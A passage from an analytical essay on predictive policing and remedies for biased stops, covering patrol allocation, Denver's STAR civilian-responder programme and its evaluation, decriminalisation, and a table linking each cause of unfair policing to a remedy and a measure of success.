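Robbery in Millbrook falls by a third, but stops of innocent people there fall by only a ninth, because the department still allocates the same total number of patrol hours. Stops in Fairview rise by a third, although nothing has changed there. Millbrook gets the full benefit only if the city also reduces patrols. This is a gap in the safety-net proposal. Hung and Yen identify police action as the main cause of discrimination, but they aim most of their remedy at poverty and other conditions that lead to crime. They expect fairer conditions to make policing fairer in time, but until then residents will be stopped less only if someone changes the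 patrol orders.

### Sending someone other than the police

Some of the problems that bring police to a neighbourhood don't need an officer. Since June 2020, Denver's Support Team Assisted Response (STAR) programme has sent a mental health clinician and a paramedic to emergency calls about, for example, trespassing, drunkenness or mental distress, as long as there is no sign of a weapon or violence. The people they meet can't be searched or arrested during the visit unless someone calls the police.

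In a 2022 study, Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne of Stanford University evaluated the programme's first six months. The programme's team worked only in the daytime on weekdays, in eight of the city's 36 police precincts, and answered 748 calls. Dee and Pyne compared changes in reported crime in those eight precincts with changes in the other 28. Reports of the minor offences the programme targeted fell by 34 percent, or nearly 1,400 offences. They found no detectable change in more serious crime.

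Part of the fall comes from a change in who writes the reports. Suppose police answer 100 calls about people who are drunk or distressed and record an offence in 30. If clinicians answer the same calls and record none, recorded crime falls by 30 offences even though the people the calls are about behave no differently. Some offences, such as resisting arrest, can't happen without an officer. The people involved still benefit, because they leave without a criminal record. Sending clinicians would also keep those encounters out of the data that a forecast might use later.

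Reported offences also fell at hours when the van was not running, which suggests a real change in behaviour. A person who gets treatment on Tuesday afternoon may not cause another call that night. Still, a fall of nearly 1,400 offences from 748 calls is surprisingly large. Repeated trouble involving the same people could explain it, but so could other changes in those precincts in 2020, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder were affecting cities everywhere.

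STAR does little about the stops that result from forecasts. Its staff respond to calls, while officers on directed patrol look for people to question. PredPol's maps mostly forecast burglary, car theft and assault, which nobody proposes sending paramedics to interrupt. The Denver study measured reported crime, not racial gaps in stops or searches, so it can't show that the programme made policing more equal. It does support Alex Vitale's claim that people other than police could do some police work at least as well.

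Cities can also reduce police contact without sending anyone. A council could tell officers not to pull drivers over for a single broken light, or decriminalize minor drug possession. Police would then have fewer lawful reasons to stop someone in a flagged square, whatever the map shows. Officers might find other reasons, so a city would need to count all stops, not just the prohibited kind, to find out.

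Replacing police is much harder where violence is involved, because larger police forces appear to prevent homicides. READI is the more relevant experiment there, but its main result was null. The evidence so far justifies moving minor calls to other services now. For shootings, it makes more sense to fund programmes like READI alongside the police, and to reduce patrols if violence falls.

### What would count as success

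Adopting a policy or having a tool pass a test does not prove that residents are better off, though city councils often present it that way. The table matches each explanation with the remedy it supports and with a result that would be stronger evidence of benefit to residents. Several explanations can be true in the same city, so a council may need remedies from more than one row.

| If the cause is | A suitable remedy is | It worked if |
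|---|---|---|
| Records that misrepresent crime | Better data, corrections for where police patrolled, or a different choice of crimes to predict | Forecasts move closer to a measure of crime that doesn't come from police, and patrols follow |
| Forecasts that send police to people or places they would otherwise leave alone | A limit or ban on the tool | Police contacts fall among people or places it used to flag, compared with similar ones it didn't, and no informal list replaces it |
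| Officers' decisions about whom to stop | Tighter grounds for stops and searches, with supervision | Stops per patrol hour and hit rates become more equal in comparable places, and fewer innocent people are stopped |
| Orders and rewards that answer risk with stops | Patrols without routine searches, or offers of work and treatment | Shootings fall in a randomised comparison without a rise in arrests or searches |
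| Using police for problems that others could handle | Medical or social responders, and fewer minor offences that justify a stop | Total police contact falls, while injuries and repeat emergencies do not rise |
| Segregation and poverty that concentrate crime | Investment in housing, schools, health and jobs, with patrols reduced as crime falls | Gaps in victimisation narrow in surveys and death records, and gaps in police contact narrow with them |
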